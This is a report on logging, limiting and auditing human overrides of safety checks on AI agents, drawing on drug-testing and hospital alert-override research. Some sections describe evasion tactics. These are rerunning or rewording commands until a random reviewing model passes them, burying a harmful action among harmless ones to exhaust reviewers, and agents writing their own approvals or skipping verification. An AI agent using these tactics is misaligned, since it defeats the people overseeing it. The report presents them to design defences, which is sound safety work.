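Companies still release batches because they passed a retest. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a maker of skin products in Orlando, Florida (FDA's *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (2026)). The company's tests had found *Staphylococcus aureus* in one batch and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in another, both bacteria that can cause infections. When the retests passed, the company released the batches without thoroughly investigating the first results. Bacteria don't spread evenly through a product, so a clean second sample is weak evidence that the first result was wrong.

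A July letter to ABS Corporation, a veterinary drug maker in Nebraska, describes an even clearer case. According to the trade article *FDA Warning Letter*, the company retested three bottles of a product after a confirmed failure. Two of the three failed, but the company averaged the results and released the batch, 33 years after the Barr ruling.

ABS also raised an upper limit after 17 samples of a tablet product exceeded it, crossing out the old limit in the batch record and writing in a higher one without documenting a reason. A developer could do the same to an agent check by editing its threshold, and the same action would then genuinely pass. The old limit presumably stayed legible on paper, but a reader can recover an old software threshold only if the record includes the version of the check.

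The FDA writes these letters after inspectors find violations, so they show that the practice continues but not how common it is.

### The arithmetic of repeated testing

Suppose a bad batch fails each test with probability 0.8, and one result has no effect on the next. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A laboratory that tests up to five times and accepts any pass would release the bad batch about 67% of the time. With up to ten tests, it would do so about 89% of the time.

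The rule for retests matters more than the number of retests. The table shows the chance of release under four rules for a bad batch, a borderline batch that fails half its tests, and a good batch that fails 5% of its tests.

| What happens after a failed first test | Bad batch | Borderline batch | Good batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retest | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| Up to four retests, and one pass is enough | 67% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
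| Two retests, and both must pass | 23% | 63% | 99.5% |
| Seven retests, and all must pass | 20% | 50% | 98.5% |

The third row is Barr's rule without the averaging. It lets through few additional batches that are clearly bad, but makes borderline ones considerably more likely to pass. The last row, which matches the FDA's example, rescues about 70% of the good batches that failed by chance and almost none of the others. That is a strong answer to the worry that a strict rule wastes good medicine. The number seven isn't special, though. After comparing the arguments, the statistician Torbeck concluded in *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion* that Barr's seven out of eight "may be as good as any".

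No retesting rule can lower the 20% in the first row, because those bad batches pass the first test and nobody retests them. Catching them would require a better test.

### Rerunning an AI reviewer

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a reviewing model may block an action once and allow the identical action a minute later. If each review independently has an 80% chance of blocking a bad action, an agent that tries five times has a 67% chance of getting it through, the same as the bad batch.

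In practice, the answers are likely to be correlated, because the model reads the same command each time and may make the same mistake. Suppose an agent attempts 100 different bad actions, up to five times each, and the reviewer blocks 80% of them on the first try:

- If every answer is independent, about 67 of the actions eventually get through.
- If the reviewer always gives the same answer about the same action, only the original 20 get through, however often the agent tries.
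- If half the actions are of each kind, about 44 get through.

A single miss rate, such as the 17% for Anthropic's classifier, doesn't show whether misses are random or the classifier always misses the same cases. If misses are random, at least one of five attempts would get through 61% of the time, but if the classifier always misses the same cases, the figure stays at 17%. Anthropic could find out by running the classifier several times on each case. Claude Code pauses after three blocks in a row, much as a laboratory limits retests, and if misses are random, this would reduce the 61% to 43%. An agent that rewords its command on each attempt probably makes the classifier's answers less correlated, which raises the agent's chance of success.

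A team can also make a reviewer stricter by running it five times on every action and requiring five passes. If the answers are independent, only 0.03% of bad actions would get through, but a reviewer that wrongly blocks 5% of good actions in a single run would block 23% of them. If the reviewer instead repeats its first answer every time on half of the bad actions, about 10% of all bad actions would still get through.

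## The reasons clinicians give for overriding drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If it finds a possible danger, it shows a warning, and the doctor can usually cancel the order or override the warning. Many hospitals ask for a reason for the override, typically chosen from a menu. Hospitals have logged millions of these overrides, and researchers have compared samples of them with patients' charts, so there is far more measured evidence about them than about bypassed trips or overridden agent checks.

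### How often clinicians override alerts

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*. The newest figures are similar. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) report an average of 79.8% for drug-drug interaction alerts, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives a higher average, 90%, from 16 studies. Nearly all the variation among those 16 came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so neither average is a good estimate of the rate at a particular hospital.

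Researchers often attribute overrides to alert fatigue, which can lead clinicians to override important alerts along with the rest and may also affect programmers who approve agents' commands. But Ray and Wilson (2026) point out that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined. A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued, because clinicians who read every alert carefully would also override most of them if most were wrong.

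### Whether the overrides were right

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues reviewed individual cases to find out whether overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode about half of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers classified 53% of the overrides as appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts that recommended a change because of the patient's kidneys. Clinicians overrode 78% of those kidney alerts, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*.

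*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) found a similar pattern over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate. The rate was 98% for duplicate drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 2.2% for alerts that recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

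The results for drug interaction alerts can be worse. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 alerts from a newly installed system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them, and chart reviewers judged 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 87% of the alerts for the highest-priority interactions, and reviewers judged almost none of those overrides appropriate.

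Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston also checked whether patients were harmed. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017 and found 81.6% appropriate. Reviewers then looked for injuries from the drugs without knowing how the pharmacists had judged each override. Among patients who received the drug, they found 16.5 definite or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

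This is good evidence that the pharmacists' judgements reflected real differences in risk, but the gap in injury rates may be overstated. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. The researchers also counted one kind of abnormal heart tracing as an injury, and the pharmacists had considered earlier tracings when judging the overrides, so part of the link may come from using tracings for both. The rates also imply that about three quarters of the injuries followed appropriate overrides, because these were much more common, so patients need monitoring even after an appropriate override.

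### Override rate and override quality

The same studies show how little the override rate reveals about whether people were right:

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney alerts, outpatients | 78% | 12% |
| Kidney alerts, Boston intensive care | 97% | Most |
| Alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, Boston intensive care | 2% | 14% |
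| All interaction alerts in the newly installed system | 96% | 45% |
| High-priority interaction alerts in the same system | 87% | 0.5% |

The Boston hospital's intensive care staff overrode kidney alerts even more often than the outpatient clinicians did, and they were mostly right. About half of the overrides that the pharmacists reviewed concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the warnings had little clinical importance. With the alerts for older patients, an administrator who looked only at the 2% rate would have had no reason to worry, yet most of the few overrides were mistakes. (There were only 21 of them in the sample, so the 14% is rough.)

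A high override rate may mean that the check is poor. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, researchers reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs with high override rates and found only 7.3% clinically relevant. Overriding every alert without reading it would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts they expected to be less relevant, so the figure doesn't apply to all of the system's alerts.

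Sometimes a single fault in a rule causes many of the false alarms, and telling doctors to pay more attention can't fix it. At a large Belgian teaching hospital, two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together caused almost half of 38,409 "very severe" alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Some false alarms there occurred because the software compared prescriptions over too long a period. The Boston software had a similar fault. When a doctor stopped one blood thinner and ordered another, the software treated both as active and warned about the combination.

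Whether an override is judged appropriate depends on the reviewers' rules, though. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2% of overrides were judged inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were. Pharmacists at the Belgian hospital recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, but a pharmacist may let a doubtful override stand if the danger seems small. A reviewer with a strict list of forbidden combinations would count the same override as a mistake. A team that audits overrides of agent checks would have to write down its criteria first, or its figures might not be comparable from month to month.

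### Comparing the stated reason with the chart

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) tested whether clinicians did what they said they would do when they gave reasons for overriding alerts. The study used records from 36 primary care practices connected to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians at these practices had to pick a reason from a menu before they could override a serious interaction alert. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, 496 in total.

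A panel first judged 338 of these (68.2%) appropriate, based largely on the drug combination. A pharmacist then read the patients' charts for those 338. For instance, if the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended", the pharmacist looked for an order for the right test within a set time, such as three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need.

| Stated reason | Overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
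|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |

The most common reason was also the least reliable. Some of these clinicians may have meant to order the test and forgotten, while others may have picked the first plausible reason to get past the alert. The record is the same in both cases. The sample includes only the clinicians who overrode alerts the most, so clinicians in general may keep their promises more often.

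The last row covers clinicians who chose "other" and were supposed to type an explanation. Most typed nothing, but the charts usually contained a possible reason, most often that the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. This was an easier test to pass, because any plausible reason in the notes counted. Still, an auditor who trusted the menu would have accepted the "will monitor" entries and questioned the blank ones, although the charts gave more cause to question the "will monitor" entries. The presence or absence of a recorded reason therefore doesn't prove whether anyone thought about the case.

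### What long menus do to the answers

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of the menus from which clinicians choose a reason for overriding an alert. It covers a year of interaction alerts from ten US health organisations. Clinicians overrode 91% of the roughly 3.1 million alerts. The menus offered between three and 100 reasons.

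Seven of the ten organisations offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions, usually because they used one list for every kind of drug alert. Clinicians chose these reasons 84,911 times, about 4% of the time. For example, "Patient is NOT pregnant" can't explain why two drugs are safe together. These entries are useful evidence because they are visibly wrong, whereas a careless choice of "benefit outweighs risk" would look like a considered decision.

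Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one, particularly from a long list. That is plausible, but they couldn't measure it because they didn't record the order of the items or how many fitted on the screen. The length of the menu alone also doesn't explain whether people give a reason. Where reasons were optional, the organisation with 100 choices got reasons for 12% of overrides, while two organisations with three choices each got them for 8% and 82%.

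The most common kind of reason, with about 796,000 entries, was that the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions. At nearly every organisation, choosing this reason only recorded the clinician's intention, and the clinician had to order the test separately. Wright and colleagues recommend letting clinicians order the test directly from the alert. GitHub's "I'll fix it later" option similarly opens an alert for the leaked password.

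In nearly 53,000 cases, the clinician passed the responsibility to someone else, with entries such as "defer to pharmacist". The software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist, so the clinician could believe the pharmacist would deal with the interaction while the pharmacist assumed the clinician already had. Wright and colleagues suggest that the software should make the clinician name the responsible person and make that person approve the order.

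Another 12,000 or so entries came from clinicians who agreed with the alert. Some systems didn't let them use the alert window to stop the patient's existing drug, so they had to override the warning, order the new drug and then remember to stop the old one. These entries still count toward the override rate.

### Requiring a reason, and what free text adds

Requiring a reason does not ensure that prescribers give one. Six US veterans' medical centres required prescribers to type a reason in their own words when they overrode the most serious interaction alerts. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, found that 53% of the responses for these alerts were blank. The software probably accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer.

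Two pharmacists rated a reason useful if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had acted to reduce the danger. Only 20% of all responses met this standard, or about 43% of those containing any text. For example, "Patient has been taking combination" usually failed because it didn't state whether the patient had tolerated the drugs. The prescribers may have thought a fuller answer unnecessary because their colleagues could read the whole medical record.

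The software also asked for only one comment per session and attached it to every alert from that session. A comment about one pair of drugs could therefore appear as the reason for overriding a warning about a different pair. An agent pipeline that let an engineer approve ten failed actions with one comment would create the same problem.

Free text is still worth collecting because it can include reasons missing from the menu. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. The menu listed mostly next steps, such as "will review chart". In 98 typed comments, doctors explained that another physician was responsible, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, that they disagreed with the recommendation, or that the alert disrupted their work. Such comments can help the alert's maintainers correct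 it.

Wright and colleagues didn't collect typed reasons because their earlier work suggested that these often contained private patient information and sometimes passwords.

### Removing low-value alerts

If most alerts are wrong, it makes sense to remove the worst ones. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019 (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*). They limited the alerts to drug interactions considered high-risk for intensive care patients, and the units switched to the new version one after another in random order. Among 9,887 patients, the change reduced the rate at which staff gave high-risk drug combinations by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

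This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the trial was randomised and measured which drugs patients received rather than what clinicians clicked. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the change introduced them, so the 12% combines the benefit of removing bad alerts with the benefit of adding good ones.

The Boston hospital had spent years trimming the alerts in its own software, but it lost those adjustments when it switched to a commercial system in May 2015. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode some types significantly more often. The new system also showed alerts at a later step in the ordering process, which may explain part of the change.

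Fewer alerts don't guarantee better decisions. The Harvard practices had already removed many false alarms, but the panel still judged nearly a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate. Patients may also gain little even when clinicians heed the alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The true effect could be anything from 44% lower odds of harm to 34% higher.

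### Hard stops

A hospital can also use a hard stop, an alert that clinicians cannot override. HashiCorp's "hard mandatory" policy rules work the same way. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the results of the best-known trial, which tested a slightly softer version of a hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to two groups. In one group, clinicians who ordered the antibiotic saw an on-screen warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past the warning only by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was to prevent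 a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the danger, as was the hospital's usual practice.

After 57% of the hard-stop alerts, clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the alerts in the other group. These figures don't measure how many patients avoided the combination, and a clinician who got the drug by phoning the pharmacy may have counted as a success. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

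The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to half the clinicians. It then ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had delayed or missed treatment. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin one day and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts had involved only 52 patients in that group, so about one in 13 was affected.

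Strom and Schinnar don't claim that the hard stop did more harm than good. To find out, someone would have had to review the records of patients who received both drugs and count the bleeding that resulted. The board had evidence of delays but no count of the bleeding avoided, and stopping was reasonable on that evidence. A log of alerts and responses would have shown only the improvement from 13.5% to 57%. The researchers found the delays because they checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed.

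Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hospitals should use such alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. The example given was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A later review of hard stops, which TechTarget quotes, recommends carefully assessing possible harms and involving users in the design. One study in that review suggested that clinicians accepted hard stops because they rarely encountered them.

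The Harvard practices' software followed a similar principle. For a life-threatening interaction, the clinician had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For a serious one, the clinician could override the alert by giving a reason, and for a minor one, the software showed a notice without interrupting the order. This reserves the hard stop for cases where a wrong override could kill someone, but it works only if people classify the interactions correctly. In Philadelphia, the interaction was dangerous enough to justify a strong warning, but some patients still needed the drugs without delay.

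## An override record for agent checks: fields, limits and audits

People at software companies, refineries, offshore platforms, NASA, drug laboratories and hospitals overrode failed checks for good and bad reasons. A later reader could tell the good reasons from the bad only if the original result had survived and somebody had compared the stated reason with other evidence. An agent pipeline also needs the original result and that comparison, but its checks differ from a refinery's trips in several ways.

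A plant with 100 safety instruments might expect five to fail in a year. Agents would produce many more failures because they make far more decisions. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions, the reviewing model denied seven. At that rate, a company whose agents took a million actions a month would have about 700 denials. Nobody could sign a permit for every action, but a small team could keep careful records of 700 denials a month if software filled in most of the fields.

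The verdicts are also less certain. An engineer can compare a level sensor with a second instrument, but people may disagree about whether an agent's action was too risky even after studying it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions, many of them hard cases, in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer judged 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less, but a team should expect to disagree about some overrides even after an audit.

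An agent can also write a convincing case for its own action. If an engineer pastes it into the reason field, the entry looks careful but contains no independent judgement. Developers may use the record to train the next version of the agent or the check, so one careless approval can affect many later actions.

Few of the practices recommended below have been tried on agents. Bilal and colleagues label evidence from other fields separately so that readers don't mistake it for evidence about agents, and this section does the same. "Tested" means somebody has measured the practice with AI agents or the people who oversee them. "Borrowed" means another field or an existing product uses it, and "reasoned" means it rests only on argument or arithmetic.

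### One record, filled in

Nobody may edit a verdict. The program that runs the check writes the verdict as soon as it has one. When a person decides what to do, the approval software records the disposition in a separate entry that refers to the verdict by number.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to tidy up a test server, and the agent tries to delete a database table. A reviewing model fails the action because the request didn't mention deleting data. The engineer knows the table is disposable and allows the deletion.

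| Entry | Field | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict 48211** | Time | Dec. 3, 14:02:10 | Borrowed: laboratories |
| | Agent and session | Version 8, session 5512 | Reasoned |
| | Exact action | Delete table "orders_old" on test server 2; command fingerprint 9c1f | Borrowed: Codex |
| | Check and environment | Reviewing model 3.4, rules 112, server settings 57 | Reasoned |
| | Verdict and reason | Fail: "deletes data; the request said only to tidy up" | Borrowed: SARIF, Codex |
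| | Earlier attempts | None | Borrowed: laboratories |
| **Disposition 48219** | Verdict it refers to | 48211 | Borrowed: GitHub |
| | Time and disposition | 14:09:45, allowed by override | Borrowed: Terraform |
| | Decided by | Engineer A, using their own login | Borrowed: laboratories |
| | Kind of reason | The check is wrong about this action | Borrowed: GitHub, hospitals |
| | Reason and its author | "Old test data, nothing uses it"; written by Engineer A | Reasoned |
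| | Evidence | Server's query log: nobody has read the table for 30 days | Borrowed: refineries |
| | Compensating measure | Copy of the table saved at 14:07 and kept for 14 days | Borrowed: refineries |
| | Scope and expiry | One run of command 9c1f, before 15:09 | Borrowed: Codex, GitHub |
| **Execution 48220** | Result | Ran once at 14:10:02, under disposition 48219 | Reasoned |
| **Audit 49006** | Judgement | Sound; the auditor didn't know the outcome | Borrowed: hospitals |
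| | Use in training | May train the check but not the agent | Reasoned |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the full command. If the agent changes even one character, the code changes and the override no longer applies.

Jarmak links each verdict to the versions of the thing checked and of the check itself, and to the environment the check ran in, so that a loosened rule can't be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

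The engineer fills in only four fields by hand: the kind of reason, the reason itself, the evidence and the compensating measure. The menu for the first field needs only three choices: the check is wrong, the check is right but the team accepts the risk, or there is an emergency. Accepting the risk is a waiver, and somebody should review it later even if nothing goes wrong. A longer menu would encourage the random choices that hospitals found.

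The evidence field exists because of accidents like the one at Sterigenics, where an honest reason was based on a false belief. It should point to something the engineer looked at directly, such as the server's own log, rather than the agent's summary of it.

Bypasses and standing exemptions belong in the same register, with a start time, an end time and an owner. Where possible, the check should keep running in the background without blocking actions, a practice borrowed from refineries, where alarms keep running during a bypass. If that takes too many resources, the team could run the check on a random tenth of the exempted actions and still estimate how many fail. The sampling suggestion is this report's own reasoning.

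### Why the agent must not write to the register

An agent with write access to the record could enter an approval that nobody gave. It may do this without malice, simply to finish its task, much as another agent retried a failed deployment with a flag to skip verification. The agent should therefore supply only the proposed action, and other programs should write every entry.

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a way to enforce this. A separate program, called a proxy, stands between the agent and its tools. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so every call has to pass through it. The proxy decides whether to permit each call without using a language model, and logs both permissions and denials. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results.

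*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also puts the rules, monitoring and human override for robots in a layer outside the agent. In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer stopped about 96% of unauthorised actions. The other designs that filtered actions before execution did equally well, so the trials don't show that a separate layer blocks more. The better argument for separation is that engineers can inspect, test and change the rules without touching the agent. The recommendation to keep the register out of the agent's reach is therefore strong, but it rests on reasoning rather than the trial results.

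### Append-only and hash-chained logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. If Engineer A later learns that someone did need the table, a new entry records that and the old one stays. Racioppi applies the same rule to permission given after the fact. The approver adds a signed entry, and the original denial remains in the log.

A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function is the calculation that produces a fingerprint, and in a chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

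hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of entry *i*, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone changes verdict 48211 from fail to pass, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. Racioppi's design periodically sends checkpoints to an outside timestamping service, so any later change to the entries before a checkpoint shows up as a mismatch.

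An entry is protected only from the next checkpoint onward. With hourly checkpoints, an operator could delete an entry 20 minutes after it was written, recalculate the rest and leave no trace. More frequent checkpoints narrow this gap, and so does having a second party sign the entries.

Like a signature, a hash chain can't supply missing entries, correct false ones or show that an override was wise. For most teams, these problems are more likely than deliberate tampering, as they were on the offshore platforms and at NASA before Challenger. For a small team, a database that doesn't allow deletion, plus a daily copy held by another department, would probably give most of the benefit. Append-only records come from drug laboratories, and hash chains come from older systems for timestamping documents.

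Permanent logs create a privacy problem, because people sometimes type passwords or personal details into a reason field. Racioppi's log can store a fingerprint of a sensitive value instead of the value itself, so somebody can later prove what the value was. For short values, the software has to mix in random data first, or an attacker could find the value by trying every possibility. A simpler precaution is to scan the reason for secrets before saving it.

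### What to report each month

The earlier example of a thousand-action month, with 60 failures and 45 overrides, could produce this report:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Failure rate before overrides | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
| Actions that ran without a verdict | 12 more |
| Override rate | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Overrides that auditors judged wrong | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Most-overridden rule | 28 of the 45 overrides |
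| Open exemptions by age | 9 under 30 days, 4 between 30 and 90 days, 3 older (oldest: 211 days) |

The override rate means little without the audit result on the line below it, as the hospital studies showed. Here, the auditors agreed with 39 of the 45 overrides, so the check is a poor one, because at least 39 of its 60 failures stopped an action that should have gone ahead.

Breaking the overrides down by rule can change the conclusions again. Suppose only one of the 28 overrides of the most-overridden rule was wrong. The other five mistakes then fall among the remaining 17 overrides, where people were wrong 29% of the time. The team should repair the first rule and look closely at how people handle the others, neither of which it would have concluded from the overall error rate of 13%.

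The team should report the age of each exemption, because the reason for an old one may no longer apply. NASA, for example, had waivers that nobody had reviewed for ten years. The team should also report the version of each check, and start a new line on any graph when the version changes.

None of these measures counts bad actions that the check passed. Estimating those requires examining a sample of passes too. Most of the measures are adapted from ones used in hospitals and process plants, and nobody has tested whether reporting them makes agents safer.

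### Limits on overrides

| Limit | Suggested rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single use | An override covers one run of one exact action | Borrowed: Codex, Terraform |
| Expiry | A check may be in bypass for 72 hours in total in any 30 days | Borrowed from process plants; the running total is reasoned |
| Second person | Required for production data, security settings and anything hard to undo | Borrowed: GitHub, refineries |
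| No override | A short list, such as sending passwords outside the company | Borrowed: Claude Code, hospitals |
| Forced repair | Ten overrides of one rule in 30 days, or three that auditors judge wrong | Reasoned |
| Reviewer's load | A daily maximum per person | Reasoned, with support from a simulation |

The numbers are starting points, and a team should change them once it has its own data.

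Because the limit applies to the running total, an engineer who switches a check off for 24 hours and renews the bypass each morning exceeds the limit on the fourth request. The check then comes back on unless its owner agrees to change or retire it permanently.

The second person should see the action and the evidence before the first person's conclusion, and should preferably come from another team. If software can settle the question directly, that is better than getting another person's approval.

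The no-override list should be short because the check will sometimes be wrong, as the Philadelphia hospitals found when a near-total block delayed treatment. Someone who still needs the action should be able to do it by hand, under their own login, with an entry in the register.

Standing exemptions need limits on which actions they cover. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, not counting success in one class as evidence for another, and always requiring approval for some actions. For example, a year of safe deployments to test servers doesn't show that an agent can deploy safely to production.

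Forced repair is probably the most useful of these limits. After a rule's tenth override, its owner has to find out whether the rule or the agent is at fault and fix the problem by a set date. People can still override the rule during the repair, because the limit is on how long the owner can take.

### How many requests one person can review

Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. For a reviewer who tired after 50 reviews, the best option was to send the riskiest 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with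 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

The percentages are high because Turan chose hard cases and the automated guard was weak on them. The overall pattern follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so the simulation can't show that they do. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions, which is consistent with that assumption. But they missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, so even a fresh reviewer is much less reliable than Turan assumed.

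An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%. With about 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time under both policies.

A daily maximum is useful only if extra requests wait for another reviewer. If they went through automatically, an attacker could avoid review by filling the queue. A team could set the maximum by planting test cases at different points in the day and seeing when reviewers start to miss them.

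### Whether limits drive overrides out of the record

Engineers who reach a limit on overrides may stop recording them and instead switch the check off, write an allow rule, edit the threshold or run the command themselves. The register would then show fewer overrides, but the team would learn less. AWS and a former FDA official warned of effects like this, and Meiklejohn's emergency was an example.

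The objection is right about limits that block ordinary work or count against the person who records an override. It is weaker against a limit that triggers a repair of the check, since the engineer can still finish the job. But people will still avoid the register if recording the tenth override means they have to do the repair. Whoever maintains the check should do it instead, and managers shouldn't rank engineers by their number of overrides.

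The recorded route also has to be quicker than the alternatives. In an emergency, the engineer should be able to override with one short reason and fill in the rest within a day, because an incomplete entry is much better than none.

A team can watch for displacement by counting bypasses and exemptions alongside overrides. If overrides fall from 45 to 12 in the month after a new limit, while actions let through by exemptions rise from 200 to 600, people have probably moved their overrides to the exemptions, and the limit needs changing. The objection still fully applies to the few actions that nobody may override, which is another reason to keep that list short. These points rest on reasoning, and a company could test them by introducing a limit in some teams before others.

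### Auditing a random sample

An auditor should judge overrides without knowing how they turned out, because the outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless or a reckless one look fine. The auditor sees the action, the check's verdict and the evidence available at the time. It helps to mix in failures that people didn't override, without marking which are which. The auditor then decides whether each action should have run, which also reveals good actions that people blocked. Blind judging is borrowed from hospital research, while the mixing is based on reasoning alone.

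If the auditor finds no bad overrides in a random sample of 60, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.9% of its overrides were bad. If the true share of bad overrides is *p*, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. When *p* is 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a clean sample would be unlikely if 5% or more of the overrides were bad.

That may not be reassuring enough, because 29 overrides in a month with 600 could still have been bad. A clean sample of 30 gives an upper limit of 9.5%, and getting the limit below 1% takes 299 clean cases. One bad override in a sample of 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. A team with only 45 overrides should audit them all.

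The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad override. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, a clean sample of 60 gives an upper limit of about 7%.

Random samples can also miss rare, serious cases. In an example from Jarmak, a sample of 100 items that mirrors the normal workload contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling the dangerous group more heavily addresses this, but the results must then be weighted by group size. Suppose 540 of 600 overrides concern low-risk actions and 60 concern production. The auditor examines all 60 production overrides and 60 low-risk ones, and finds three bad overrides in the production group (5%) and six in the low-risk group (10%). Pooling the samples gives 7.5%, but the correct overall estimate is 9.5%, because low-risk overrides are nine times as common.

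Two auditors should judge some of the same cases. A high rate of agreement can mislead when nearly everything passes, because two auditors who passed every case would always agree but would find no failures. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders agree on 90 of 100 cases, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44.

### Planted failures and missing entries

An auditor can test reviewers as well as the check by planting failures, which are actions that look dangerous but can't do any harm. If the check fails a planted action, the auditor can ask for an override and see whether the reviewer refuses. Anthropic's experiment worked in much the same way, by changing only the text of a prompt. Planting has therefore been tested as a way to measure reviewers, but nobody has shown that it makes them more careful.

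A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers refuse. If they refuse 18 of 20, their true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Reviewers should know that planted cases occur, and auditors should remove those cases from the monthly figures. Auditors should also confirm that refused actions stay blocked. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which a person can record a rejection but the action can still run.

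To find missing entries, the team has to compare the register with logs from the systems the agent acted on, such as the database server or the mail gateway. Every action that ran should match a pass, an override or a listed exemption. In the thousand-action month, the register listed 985 actions that ran (940 passes and 45 overrides). The servers logged 997, so 12 had no verdict in the register. The cause might be a bypass, an undocumented exemption or a fault in the logging.

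This comparison comes from the offshore inspections. Racioppi plans a similar test for Mandato and will treat even one missing record as a defect. The test will include deliberate restarts and breakdowns, since software often loses records when it breaks down.

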